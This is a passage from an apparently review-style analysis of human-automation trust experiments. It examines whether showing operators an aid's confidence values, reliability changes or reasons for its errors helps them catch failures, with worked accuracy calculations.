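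But rejecting all the low-confidence advice would be the right policy. On the 2001 figures, pilots would stall in about 71 of every 100 encounters if they used the 25% advice and about 53 if they used the 50% advice, against 30 if they relied on their own judgment. Only the 89% advice is above the break-even reliability of 83%. Pilots who rejected all the low-confidence advice would miss some good advice (disuse), but they would more often avoid following bad advice (misuse). They could reduce the disuse only by finding another way to tell the good low-confidence advice from the bad.

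A confidence of 25% is an odd value for this aid to display. If the only possible answers are wing and tailplane, an aid that gives "wing" a 25% chance should report "tailplane" with 75% confidence. Low values make more sense if the aid chooses among more than two answers, or if the number describes the quality of its data rather than the probability that it is right. Pilots could reasonably have understood the number in any of these ways, and each would call for a different response.

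Displaying high confidence may make pilots more likely to accept wrong advice as well as correct advice. At 89% confidence, 11 of every 100 pieces of advice are wrong. Spain and Bliss later found, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, that students searching radar images for targets made more false alarms as the displayed confidence rose.

### The equipment failures that every pilot missed

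The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session. Every pilot in both groups missed it. Price reports that McGuirl and Sarter took this as a favorable sign that the confidence display had not added to the demands on attention. Price rightly objects that when no one detects a failure, the detection rate can't show whether one group had less attention to spare than the other.

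The result does indicate that even instructors, with or without the graph, had too little attention left for a task the experimenters had explicitly given them. The project's researchers had worried about this from the start. Bragg and colleagues warn that another visual display could overload pilots, and they describe a separate study in which 24 pilots received information about ice through vibrations on the skin. The confidence graph gave pilots one more thing to look at. It evidently didn't take so much attention that they flew worse, but it may have had smaller drawbacks that the panel task could not detect.

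### How much does the design support?

Comparing the groups is a reasonable test of whether pilots with an imperfect icing aid do better when they see changing confidence values than when they see only an overall figure. Each pilot flew enough approaches to receive wrong advice about eight times, if the aid's overall reliability held for that pilot. The group with the updated display did better on stalls, reversals and estimates of accuracy, which is stronger evidence than a difference on a single questionnaire.

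Neither group flew without the aid, so the experiment cannot show whether the updated group did better than unaided pilots would have, or whether pilots should have the aid at all. The fixed group may have been a weak standard for comparison. If the 2001 results carried over, the aid made those pilots stall more often, and a display could have halved that harm without making the aid better than none. A third group of 15 pilots with no aid would have answered the question.

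The graph also showed both the current confidence value and its recent history. Pilots might have used only the latest value, or the changing line might have been a useful reminder that the aid's reliability varied, even if they paid little attention to the exact values. A group that saw only the current value, or one that received a general warning about varying reliability, could have separated these explanations.

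The benefit depends on how closely the confidence value tracked the aid's accuracy. McGuirl and Sarter, as quoted by Price, define system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". This definition assumes the prediction is accurate, which a designer would have to achieve. The aid was conceptually based on a neural network, but its three fixed confidence levels look like values the experimenters chose, and the network that Bragg and colleagues describe produced no confidence value. Price finds the link between confidence and accuracy less clearly defined in this study than in the later one by Spain and Bliss, where the experimenters tied each confidence value to how often a target was present. The result is therefore best read as showing what pilots can do with a trustworthy value. Building an icing system that can supply one is a separate problem, and a difficult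 one if turbulence distorts the measurements the system would use to estimate its own accuracy.

Spain objects to the claim that the display improved trust calibration, because McGuirl and Sarter inferred trust from compliance, which is a behavior and not an attitude. The pilots' more accurate estimates of the aid's reliability are somewhat closer to a measure of trust, but they are still beliefs about performance. This hardly matters for safety, since preventing a stall depends on what the pilot does.

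The pilots were also instructors, so they presumably had better judgment than most to fall back on when the aid's confidence was low. Later experiments that tested for the same benefit, often with students and unfamiliar tasks, had more mixed results.

Finally, the aid was wrong three times in ten, far more often than an airline would tolerate, and few pilots meet ice on 28 approaches in a row. The frequent failures regularly reminded both groups that the aid was fallible and gave the updated group plenty of practice at reading the graph. A pilot who had seen the aid succeed for years might be more complacent and so have more to gain from the display, but might also have stopped looking at it. A graph of the last five icing encounters would also mean little to a pilot who had met them over several winters, so a display in service would need to plot the last few minutes of the current encounter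 instead.

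## Have later experiments with decision aids repeated the benefit?

Later experiments with decision aids give much less encouraging results than the icing experiment did.

The experiment closest to a repeat used the vehicle-selection task described earlier, in which an aid recommends one of two uninhabited vehicles and the participant chooses between them. Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students 200 missions each. To find the better vehicle, a student had to compare travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, weight each by its stated importance, and adjust for hazards on the route. The aid was right on 75% of missions.

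For 67 of the students, each recommendation was labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being correct. The other 64 students saw the recommendations without labels. The labels were well calibrated, because in every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations and 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones were correct.

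The students were correct about 83% of the time on 20 practice missions without the aid. A student who followed the aid's advice when its confidence was high and worked alone otherwise could therefore expect to be correct 86.5% of the time, by the switching calculation given earlier.

### Labels that changed behavior but not accuracy

The labels made no significant difference to any overall result. Students accepted 88% of correct advice without labels and 89% with them, and rejected 73% and 72% of wrong advice. These rates imply that they chose the right vehicle on about 84% of missions without labels and 85% with them. Neither figure is far above what the students had managed alone in practice. Sensitivity was 1.99 without labels and 1.98 with them, and decision time, workload, trust and usability ratings were also similar.

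Yet the students did pay attention to the labels. Their behavior changed from one mission to the next, as the last two columns show.

| | No label | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 73% | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.99 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.3 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
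| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Right vehicle chosen | 84% | 82% | 88% |

The "somewhat confident" column is almost identical to the "no label" column, so students seem to have treated this advice like unlabeled advice. Only the "highly confident" label changed what they did, making them accept more of both the correct and the wrong advice.

Students took 1.7 seconds longer over somewhat confident advice than over highly confident advice, and they rated those missions as slightly harder work. They evidently gave the somewhat confident advice more thought, but they were not significantly better at telling whether it was right. Overall the labels saved almost no time or effort, because the extra time and effort students put into the missions with somewhat confident advice largely offset their savings on the other half.

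### How can people follow confidence without judging better?

Within the highly confident missions, the 5 wrong recommendations have the same label as the 45 correct ones, so the label can't help students tell them apart. It can only give students a reason to accept advice more readily, which changes bias but not sensitivity.

Across all the missions, the labels do carry information, because 60% of the correct advice has the "highly confident" label and only 20% of the wrong advice does. A student who became much more willing to agree when the label was high would get more missions right. How much more willing can be calculated. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best bias is

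c = ln(w / r) / d′

where w is the chance that the advice is wrong and r is the chance that it is right. For somewhat confident advice this gives −0.22, and the students' actual bias was −0.23, almost exactly right. For highly confident advice it gives −1.22, and the students went only to −0.53. At the best value they would have accepted about 98% of the correct advice and also 63% of the wrong advice, and chosen the right vehicle 92% of the time instead of 88%. They would have done better by catching fewer of the aid's errors, which is an uncomfortable thing to ask of anyone trained to look for them.

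But even with the best possible bias, a student whose sensitivity stayed at 1.9 would be right 88% of the time with the labels, compared with 86% without them. The experiment was too small to detect a gain of this size reliably. Judging by how much the students varied, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about two and a half percentage points either way. So the result rules out a large benefit from these labels, but not the small one that was possible.

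The experiment did detect a larger effect, from bar graphs showing how the aid had scored each vehicle. Every student saw these graphs in half of the missions, the high-transparency condition. In the group without labels, the graphs raised the share of correct advice accepted from 85% to 91%, and overall accuracy from about 82% to between 86% and 87%. Across both groups, students with the graphs also decided a second faster and rated their workload slightly lower. They hardly improved at rejecting wrong advice (72% without the graphs and 73% with them), so much of the gain in accuracy came from accepting more of the correct advice.

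Adding graphs to the confidence labels made little difference to how often students rejected wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident". They rejected 75% of it when they had both, compared with 74% when they had the label but no graphs. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected the two to work well together because the label would prompt students to look at the graphs, which would show the mistake.

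### Did graded certainty help with the colored dots?

A task tests people's ability to use an aid's confidence better when using it well would help them more. Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments come closer to such a test. Participants judged whether a picture contained more orange or more blue. In two of the three experiments, the aid's answer came with a number, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be correct.

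The aid's rating was very informative. The way the experimenters generated it implies that an answer rated 2.14 was wrong about once in 600 cases, while an answer rated 0.3 was wrong almost three times in ten. Only about one trial in seven had a rating below 0.5, but those trials contained two thirds of the aid's errors. Participants would have been right about 95.5% of the time if they had copied the aid when the rating was above 0.5 and otherwise relied on their own judgment, but they were right only about 90% of the time.

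Participants did no better with the ratings than without them. The aid raised sensitivity by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the experiment with plain answers. The second experiment with ratings also awarded points for correct answers and deducted them for errors, but there was little sign that this helped. Ideal use of the ratings would have added roughly 0.3 to the sensitivity that plain answers allowed. Bartlett and McCarley's comparison of their first two experiments was consistent with anything from a benefit of 0.27 for the ratings to a disadvantage of 0.41. This range just about excludes the full benefit, though a modest one remains possible.

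The main problem is unlikely to be that participants couldn't interpret a number on an unfamiliar scale. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested this by expressing the aid's certainty as a raw value, a likelihood ratio (such as 39:1) or a confidence rating. In a further experiment, they expressed it in words, with or without a visual scale. Performance was similar in every format and still well below the ideal.

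In the earlier experiments, the aid's answer appeared for one second before the picture, so participants had to read the rating and remember it while they looked at the dots. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people gave up some accuracy to avoid this small effort on every trial.

### Pilots who gained nothing from probabilities

An older experiment for the US Air Force found no benefit even with pilots. Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, tested 45 pilots, who averaged about 2,100 flight hours, and 45 students. Each person chose among three options in ten air combat scenarios and then in six driving problems. In one driving problem, they had to pick the fastest route that would use no more than four gallons of gas. A simulated expert system gave each option a probability of being the best. Participants saw this probability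 as a percentage, a category (high, medium or low), a bar or a rank, except for a control group, which saw none.

None of these displays significantly changed what people chose. In the combat scenarios, the students failed to pick the best option 42% of the time, compared with 23% for the pilots. The students' result is surprising, because they knew nothing about air combat and most of them were shown the system's probabilities, so they could have picked the option with the highest one every time. Endsley and Kiris suggest that the students may not have trusted the system or may not have cared about the outcome. They also had little chance to learn that the system was good, since the next scenario appeared as soon as they had chosen.

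The displays did seem to affect speed. People took 10.0 seconds on average with categories, 12.9 with no probabilities and 14.7 with percentages. These differences are less certain than the published significance levels suggest, because the analysis treats 1,425 responses from 90 people as independent. Still, percentages that add about two seconds without improving the decision are a poor choice for a fighter cockpit.

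### Following confidence is not the same as benefiting from it

Spain and Bliss obtained an apparently positive result. Their 41 students saw a radar image for one second and then received advice on whether it contained a target, with a displayed confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%. These values were accurate, since targets were present on the same percentages of trials. With clear images, the students reported a target on about 18, 13 and 8 of every 24 trials at the three levels, closely matching the displayed confidence. Spain and Bliss took this as evidence that confidence information improves trust calibration.

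A rough estimate from the published averages is that, with clear images, the students were right on about 67% of the trials on which they had advice. Someone who never looked at the images, and answered "target" when the confidence value was 75% and "no target" when it was 25%, would have done equally well. With poor images, the students were right only about 56% of the time, so they would have done better by ignoring the images and following the confidence value. They reported targets on about 79%, 60% and 40% of trials at the three confidence levels. This looks like proportional matching, which is a poor rule for action, as in the icing case.

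The aid's reputation also changed how students responded to the same confidence value, so they were not treating the value purely as a probability. Some had heard that the aid was highly advanced, and others that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and confidence was 75%, the first group reported targets on 20 of 24 trials and the second on 18.

Spain and Bliss had no group that received the advice without a confidence value, so their experiment can't show that confidence values improve people's decisions. It does show, as the vehicle experiment does, that people respond to them.

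Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) report a more convincing success, but they disclosed an aid's overall reliability, not a confidence value for each target. Their participants used a simulated rifle-mounted aid that helps soldiers tell friends from enemies. The participants' bias followed the aid's reliability more closely when the experimenters had told them what it was. This supports telling people the overall figure but leaves open whether they need more information. Bartlett and McCarley also cite the study as an example of people adjusting in the right direction but not far enough.

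General information about an aid's errors doesn't always help, either. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who knew how many false alarms to expect from an automated aid were not significantly better at detecting mines in images than people who didn't.

### Why did the icing pilots benefit?

The icing experiment differs from the others in many ways, so no one can be certain which difference mattered, though some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

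Feedback on its own is unlikely to explain why people used the aid's confidence in some experiments and not others. The students in the vehicle, dot and radar experiments all learned after every trial whether they had been right, yet the radar students changed their answers a great deal with the aid's confidence and the dot participants apparently didn't change theirs at all.

Expertise may be necessary for the benefit, but it isn't sufficient, since the Air Force pilots gained nothing from probabilities in scenarios from their own field. Those pilots looked at still pictures and chose only once, as the students did in the vehicle and dot tasks, whereas the icing pilots could reverse a recovery that wasn't working.

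People may also need confidence information less when they have good evidence of their own. The students choosing vehicles had every relevant figure on the screen and up to 25 seconds to decide, and they typically took 11. The dots stayed visible until the participant answered. The confidence value had a large effect in the radar task, where the image disappeared after one second. The Air Force students do not fit this explanation, because they had almost no useful knowledge and still did not follow the probabilities.

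Tatasciore and colleagues suggest, as a related explanation, that people depend more on confidence information when a second task leaves them less time to check the advice. They cite experiments with likelihood alarms, which use several levels to show how probable the critical event is. In some of these, people with a second task did better with likelihood alarms than with simple ones. The pilots in the icing study were also busy, and those without the confidence value were especially prone to accept wrong advice when workload was high. But the alarm evidence is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues count a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk among those that found a benefit, while Bartlett and McCarley list it among those that did not.

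The measured benefit also depends on the comparison group. The group with the icing display was compared with one that the aid may have harmed, whereas the students who chose vehicles without labels were already within a few points of the best possible score. Almost any useful display will look good when compared with no aid at all. Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions*, showed participants the probability that a route would pass within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. They made better decisions than with weather radar alone, and the benefit grew as the estimates became more accurate. A display that only marked each route "safe" or "unsafe" might have helped as much.

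### Confidence that can reverse a decision

The most promising explanation seems to be how well the confidence value separates right advice from wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the icing aid's lowest value, 25%, meant its advice was usually wrong. Some pilots said they always rejected advice at that level. In the vehicle task, even the "somewhat confident" advice was right more than half the time, so a student with no other information should have accepted it.

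The table shows how much a person with no evidence of their own could gain from the aid's confidence alone. It assumes only two possible answers and, for the icing aid, the same mix of confidence values as in the earlier calculation.

| Experiment | Displayed confidence | Right if the person accepts all advice | Right if the person accepts advice above 50% and rejects it below |
|---|---|---|---|
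| Icing aid | 89%, 50%, 25% | 70% | 79% |
| Radar targets (Spain and Bliss) | 75%, 50%, 25% | 50% | 67% |
| Vehicle selection (Tatasciore and colleagues) | 90%, 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Colored dots (Bartlett and McCarley) | Numeric rating | 93% | 93% |

In the first two rows, a low value is a reason to do the opposite of what the aid recommends, which is an easy rule to learn and apply under pressure. In the last two rows, a low value is only a reason for people to rely more on their own judgment, and they must work out how much more. Both null results are of this second kind. An earlier experiment by Selcon, which Endsley and Kiris describe, is consistent with this. Showing the probabilities of several options sped up decisions only when the probabilities clearly differed. When they were similar, people were slower than when shown nothing.

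This would limit how far the icing result extends. A calibrated aid that chooses between two answers has no reason to show a confidence below 50%, so the vehicle experiment is probably the better guide for such aids. The radar aid could show lower values because it reported only possible targets.

The explanation would be fairly easy to test in the vehicle task. If two thirds of the recommendations had a confidence of 95% and the rest 35%, the aid would still be right 75% of the time, but a student who accepted every 95% recommendation and rejected every 35% one would be right 85% of the time. If students with those labels did no better than students without them, the researchers would have to consider workload, or the chance to change one's mind, as the explanation instead.

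## Do operators catch more failures when told when the automation is less reliable?

Operators can be told when the automation is likely to be less reliable before anything goes wrong, whereas a confidence value applies to one piece of advice. Such warnings could matter most where the automation gives no advice. In the complacency experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues, participants were busy steering and managing fuel, and nothing prompted them to look at the gauges when the automation failed to correct a fault, so they needed some other way of knowing when to look.

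### Moving attention without adding to it

Suppose each uncorrected fault stays visible for 10 seconds, and an operator has time for 60 looks at the gauges in 20 minutes. In the first ten minutes the automation leaves seven faults uncorrected, and in the second ten minutes it leaves two, as in the less and more reliable blocks of the complacency experiments. If the operator spaces the looks evenly within each period, the expected results are:

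| Looks in the first period | Looks in the second period | Failures caught in the first (of 7) | Failures caught in the second (of 2) | Total caught (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 45 | 15 | 5.25 | 0.5 | 5.75 |
| 60 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 60 | 60 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

An operator who knows that reliability differs between periods can catch seven failures instead of 4.5 with the same number of looks. Without that knowledge, the operator has no reason to depart from the pattern in the first row. The last row shows the result of watching more. The operator catches every failure but needs twice as many looks, which takes time away from the steering and fuel tasks.

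The benefit is smaller when reliability differs less between the periods. If the automation left five faults in one period and four in the other, moving every look to the worse period would catch five failures instead of 4.5. If the total number of looks stays the same, the operator can catch more failures in the unreliable period only by missing more in the reliable one.

### What people look at when no one tells them

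Bagheri and Jamieson, who built the model of optimal monitoring described earlier, also ran two experiments on this task. In the first, they gave participants no information about how reliable the automation was. They replicated the experiment of Parasuraman and colleagues as closely as the published description allowed, and added eye tracking and trust ratings. They published this work as *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"* in the conference proceedings *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, edited by Vincenzi (2004).

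Twenty-four people with no experience of the simulation trained for ten minutes and then worked on the same three tasks for four 30-minute sessions, divided into ten-minute blocks. They were in four groups of six. The automation corrected 87.5% of malfunctions throughout for one group and 56.25% throughout for another. For the other two groups it alternated between these rates, starting with the higher rate for one group and the lower for the other. The experimenters warned everyone that the automation would sometimes fail, but participants did not find out when they had missed a failure.

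The group with constant, highly reliable automation detected significantly fewer failures than any other group. People using the alternating automation did significantly better even in the blocks where it was equally reliable, so the rarity of failures alone does not explain the difference. The groups did not differ significantly in steering or fuel management, so the people who missed more failures did not perform measurably better on those tasks.

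The eye tracker recorded where participants were looking 30 times a second, and Bagheri and Jamieson used these data to calculate the average time between looks at the gauges. This time was longest in the constant, highly reliable group. It rose over the first three blocks, but from the fourth it fell toward the other groups' level. Bagheri and Jamieson take this fall, like the rising efficiency in the analysis with their model, as evidence against growing complacency.

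The trust ratings also did not show that this group trusted the automation too much. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but with six people in each, the test had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference. Across all the data, higher trust went with longer gaps between looks (a correlation of 0.34) and with fewer detected failures (−0.39). So it seems too early to rule out trust as a cause.

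The group with constant, highly reliable automation also had the least confidence in their own monitoring, although this difference just missed statistical significance. Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that these participants knew the automation was imperfect, suspected they were missing failures, and so began to look more often. If so, they took about half an hour to begin correcting a mistake that a sentence of information at the start might have prevented.

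### Does telling them help?

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, tested this by telling participants how the automation's reliability depended on context. The tasks were again steering, fuel management and monitoring. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, report that participants learned the automation's reliability was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%".

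In their abstract, Bagheri and Jamieson report that the information significantly increased failure detection under constant, highly reliable automation, the condition in which people usually do worst. They attribute the increase to a more efficient division of attention, which seemed to come from a better understanding of how the automation behaved.

Du and colleagues describe the same experiment quite differently, writing that there seemed to be no evidence that the information benefited trust or task performance. Both accounts could be partly right if detection improved in that one condition while trust and the other measures stayed the same. The experimenters' own account is the better authority on whether detection improved.

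Even so, the result does not show that people moved their attention to the riskiest periods, because the automation's reliability never changed for the group that improved. They may have moved attention from the other tasks to the gauges, or spaced their looks better. The phrase "slightly under 100%" may also have helped simply by making it clear that failures would happen.

A more serious weakness is that Bagheri and Jamieson compared the informed participants with people in previous experiments, not with an uninformed group tested at the same time. Their eye-tracking replication shows how much results can differ between experiments. In the original experiment, people whose automation corrected a constant 56.25% of malfunctions did about as badly as those with the 87.5% automation. In the replication, they did much better than the 87.5% group and about as well as people with alternating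 automation. Bagheri and Jamieson suspect that some detail of the procedure differed. The original participants may have been told to concentrate on steering and fuel, while the replication treated all three tasks as equally important. If an unnoticed detail can change a group's detection rate that much, it could also make informing people appear to help.

The wording may also have limited the benefit. "Slightly above 50%" is the share of malfunctions that the automation corrects, so participants can't work out how often they will have to step in unless they also know how many malfunctions to expect. With 16 malfunctions in a block, the automation leaves seven for the participant, but with two it would leave about one.

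Du and colleagues tested whether this kind of difference matters. Their 60 participants kept a simulated swarm of drones level while using an imperfect detector to help search the drones' photographs for people who might be a threat. They could see only one of the two tasks at a time. One group learned the detector's overall reliability. Another learned its predictive values, meaning how often an alert was genuine and how often there was no threat when the detector stayed silent. A third learned the share of threats the detector caught and the share of harmless scenes it correctly left unflagged. This third group relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower than the others. The experiment compared only these three statements, so it can't show that any of them is better than saying nothing.

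### A failure that people had been led to expect

*Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden et al., 2021) addresses the problem of the comparison group by varying people's expectations within one air traffic control experiment. Participants used automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft until it missed one. The instructions led some participants to expect high reliability when the miss occurred and others to expect low reliability, although the automation had behaved the same way for all of them.

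Participants were better at detecting the failure when they expected the automation to be less reliable. This is the clearest evidence that telling people about reliability can change how well they catch failures, because neither experience nor the number of failures can explain the difference. A single failure after a long run of success is also closer to what happens in most real workplaces than seven failures in ten minutes.

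The comparison doesn't show whether people who expected low reliability became more watchful or people who expected high reliability became less so. In the second case, the warning would not have helped, and the difference would reflect harm from the reassurance. Participants who had the automation reported a lower workload than those who worked without it, but did no better on the tasks that remained manual. So people do not necessarily use spare attention well on other tasks, although the calculation with the 60 looks assumes they do.

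### Differences between aids and between displays

Gegoff and colleagues told participants roughly how reliable an aid was and also let them experience its reliability. Each of the 193 participants completed 120 missions in the vehicle-selection task. For one group, the aid was reliable on 90% of missions, and the instructions described it as "highly reliable" but not perfect. For the other, it was reliable on 65%, and the instructions described it as "only reasonably reliable" and warned that errors might be relatively common. Neither group learned the exact figure, and the reliability did not change during the experiment.

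People with the less reliable aid trusted it less (2.3 versus 3.1 on a five-point scale) and took longer over correct decisions (17.2 versus 14.3 seconds). They evidently checked more, but overall the two groups did not differ significantly in how much wrong advice they rejected. A difference appeared only among people who could see how the aid had adjusted its scores for hazards. They rejected 76% of wrong advice from the less reliable aid and 65% from the more reliable one.

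The 65% figure could mean that describing an aid as highly reliable makes people careless. It could equally be the result of experience, since participants learned after every mission whether the aid had been right. Giving both groups the same aid but different descriptions of it would separate the two explanations. Bowden and colleagues did this for a single failure.

People seem to make little use of differences in reliability between displays they monitor at the same time. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people monitor three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Eye tracking showed that participants spread their attention almost equally across the three throughout the experiment, and how well they detected failures also changed little with reliability. Foroughi and colleagues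 conclude that people by default trust or distrust a system as a whole rather than judging each part separately.

Spreading attention equally may be nearly as effective as favoring the less reliable displays. If each display handles the same number of events, the 70% display fails six times as often as the 95% display. Under the square-root rule for how often to look at automation, the best division would give about 47% of looks to the 70% display, 33% to the 85% display and 19% to the 95% display. For the same number of looks, this would reduce the total delay in noticing failures by only about 10% compared with equal shares, and failures on the 95% display would go unnoticed for about 70% longer on average. The potential gain is larger when an operator must catch each failure before a deadline, as in the gauge task.

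Participants in this experiment also failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and detected fewer failures when workload was high. Unlike a false alarm, a miss gives the operator no signal to check, so operators would need information about reliability most for detecting misses.

### When reliability changes without notice

Operators might not need to be told about changes in reliability if they could notice them on their own. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) tested this with 80 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an aid's answer, and could then change their own. They knew the aid was not always right. Over six blocks of 50 pictures, its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and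 fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. In an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, which Holland and colleagues describe, trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was getting better. Participants' use of the advice changed a little more. When the aid disagreed with their first answer, people in the rising group became more likely to switch to its answer, by about two percentage points per block, while people in the falling group became less likely to switch, by about three. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

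These changes are in the right direction but far too small. If a participant is right 65% of the time alone and makes errors independently of the aid, then when the two disagree, the aid is right 35% of the time at 50% reliability and always right at 100% reliability. The participant should therefore never switch to the aid's answer at 50% reliability and always switch at 100%. The actual switching rate changed by about 10 to 15 percentage points over the whole experiment.

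Holland and colleagues also note that participants' final accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability. This isn't good evidence that participants noticed the change, because someone who switched equally often throughout would also have become more accurate as the aid improved.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far an automated aid's reliability has to drop before people report it. They reanalyzed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first learned the aid's normal reliability, either 75% or 90%, over at least 60 cases. Over the next 100 cases, reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of the aid's answers and pressed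 a "Failure" button if they judged its reliability had dropped.

After 100 cases, a drop of 2.5 points gave a 50% chance of a report when the aid had started at 75%, compared with a drop of 4.6 points when it had started at 90%. However, the chances of a report by a typical participant, calculated from the fitted curves, suggest that people are no worse at noticing the decline of a good aid.

| Drop in reliability | Reported within 100 cases, aid started at 75% | Reported within 100 cases, aid started at 90% |
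|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the 75% aid often reported a drop that had not happened, so their lower threshold partly reflects a greater readiness to press the button. People with the 90% aid were better at distinguishing a real drop from none, which makes statistical sense. A five-point drop raises the expected number of errors in 100 cases from 10 to 15 with the 90% aid and from 25 to 30 with the 75% aid. Typical chance variation is about 3 errors with the 90% aid and more than 4 with the 75% aid, so five extra errors are easier to distinguish from chance with the 90% aid.

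Participants took time to notice even a large drop. By the same calculation, only about 14% of typical participants would have reported a 10-point drop after 20 cases, and about half after 40. A 10-point drop produces only two extra errors in 20 cases, so even a vigilant operator could not identify it quickly from the errors alone. But an operator who is told that a sensor has iced up, or that demand has become unusually erratic, can respond before the first error.

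### Who has to know what

Designers must first find out which conditions make the automation less reliable, which can take a lot of data. Suppose an aid is right 75% of the time in one condition and 70% in another. With 100 cases from each, the measured difference has a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes about 1,000 cases from each condition. Designers can collect that many cases more easily for a warehouse scanner than for an aid to icing recovery. They may do better to start from how the automation works, for example by asking which of its sensors fail in the cold.

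Operators must then recognize the condition when it arises, which is harder for "atypical demand" than for night. In the example with the gauges, an operator who recognizes the unreliable period 60% of the time, and doesn't look at the gauges otherwise, will catch 4.2 of the nine failures on average. That is slightly worse than the 4.5 from spreading 60 looks evenly, though it takes fewer looks. Where the automation can identify the condition from its own sensors, displaying the warning would be better than relying on the operator to remember it from training.

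To decide where to look, operators also need to know how much damage a failure would do, as well as where failures are more likely. If an uncaught failure in the reliable period did four times as much damage as one in the unreliable period, the two failures in the reliable period would matter more than the seven elsewhere, and the operator should watch that period more closely.

A reliable period can also become unreliable unexpectedly. Suppose the automation starts leaving seven faults uncorrected in the period operators have learned to regard as safe. An operator who had moved all 60 looks to the other period would see none of these faults and could not discover that the information was out of date. An operator who had kept 15 looks for the safe period would see about two of the seven. That is little protection against the failures, but it might be enough to make the operator doubt that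 the period is still safe.

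## Does it help to explain why the aid fails?

Telling operators when an aid is less reliable prepares them only for conditions that someone has already identified. Operators who know why the aid fails may also recognize new conditions in which it is likely to fail.

Suppose the water aid forecasts demand from the same hours in previous weeks, and reports a burst main when pressure falls further than the forecast can explain. It is less reliable by day because daytime demand is harder to forecast. An operator who knows only that the aid is less reliable by day would trust a report at eleven at night, but one who also knows why would doubt it if a televised cup final had just ended and many people were filling kettles. That operator would also watch for missed bursts on a public holiday, when demand is lower than forecast and can hide the pressure drop from a real burst.

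Knowing the cause can also help the operator judge individual reports made under the same condition. Of 100 daytime burst reports, 50 are wrong, and the operator can't tell which from the time of day alone. Suppose that for 40 of the wrong reports and 10 of the correct ones, the operator can see a reason for unusual demand. An operator who rejected those 50 and accepted the rest would be right 80 times in 100 instead of 50.

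This works only if operators can draw the right conclusions for themselves, often in a hurry. The explanation may also be incomplete. If a faulty sensor causes the other 10 wrong reports, an operator who has learned to look for unusual demand may accept them more readily than before.

### Trust that survives an error

The best-known experiments on explaining an aid's errors are in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). In three studies, students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer.

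At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Students who had this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

Perhaps students take an unexplained error as a sign that the aid could fail on anything. If they know that the aid can mistake a shadow for a person, a false alarm on a slide full of trees seems understandable, and they have less reason to doubt the aid elsewhere. But an explanation that preserves an operator's trust may not help the operator tell which of the aid's reports are false alarms caused by shadows.

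The explanation also doesn't change the aid's accuracy, so whether greater reliance helps depends on how good the aid is. Suppose a person who is right 80% of the time alone lets the aid decide half the cases, chosen at random, and after an explanation lets it decide 80% of them. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, the person's accuracy rises from 85% to 88%. With an aid that is right 65% of the time, it falls from 72.5% to 68%. An explanation can therefore reduce disuse of a good aid but also cause misuse of a bad one. To avoid the misuse, operators would need to know how often the aid fails as well as why.

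### Describing how the aid works

Designers can also describe how the aid reaches its advice and let operators work out its weaknesses. Oduor (2006), in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, tested this with a computer game in which participants tried to keep a city's population healthy by adding hospitals, housing and businesses. An aid with either high or low reliability made suggestions. Participants saw the aid's algorithm as text, as a diagram, or not at all.

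Showing the algorithm affected how much participants said they trusted the aid, whether it appeared as text or as a diagram. Oduor also reports an effect on performance, measured by the health of the city. But the city's health depends on many decisions, and it can improve because people follow more good suggestions, reject more bad ones or build better on their own. The effect on performance is therefore weak evidence that people can find an aid's faults by reading its algorithm.

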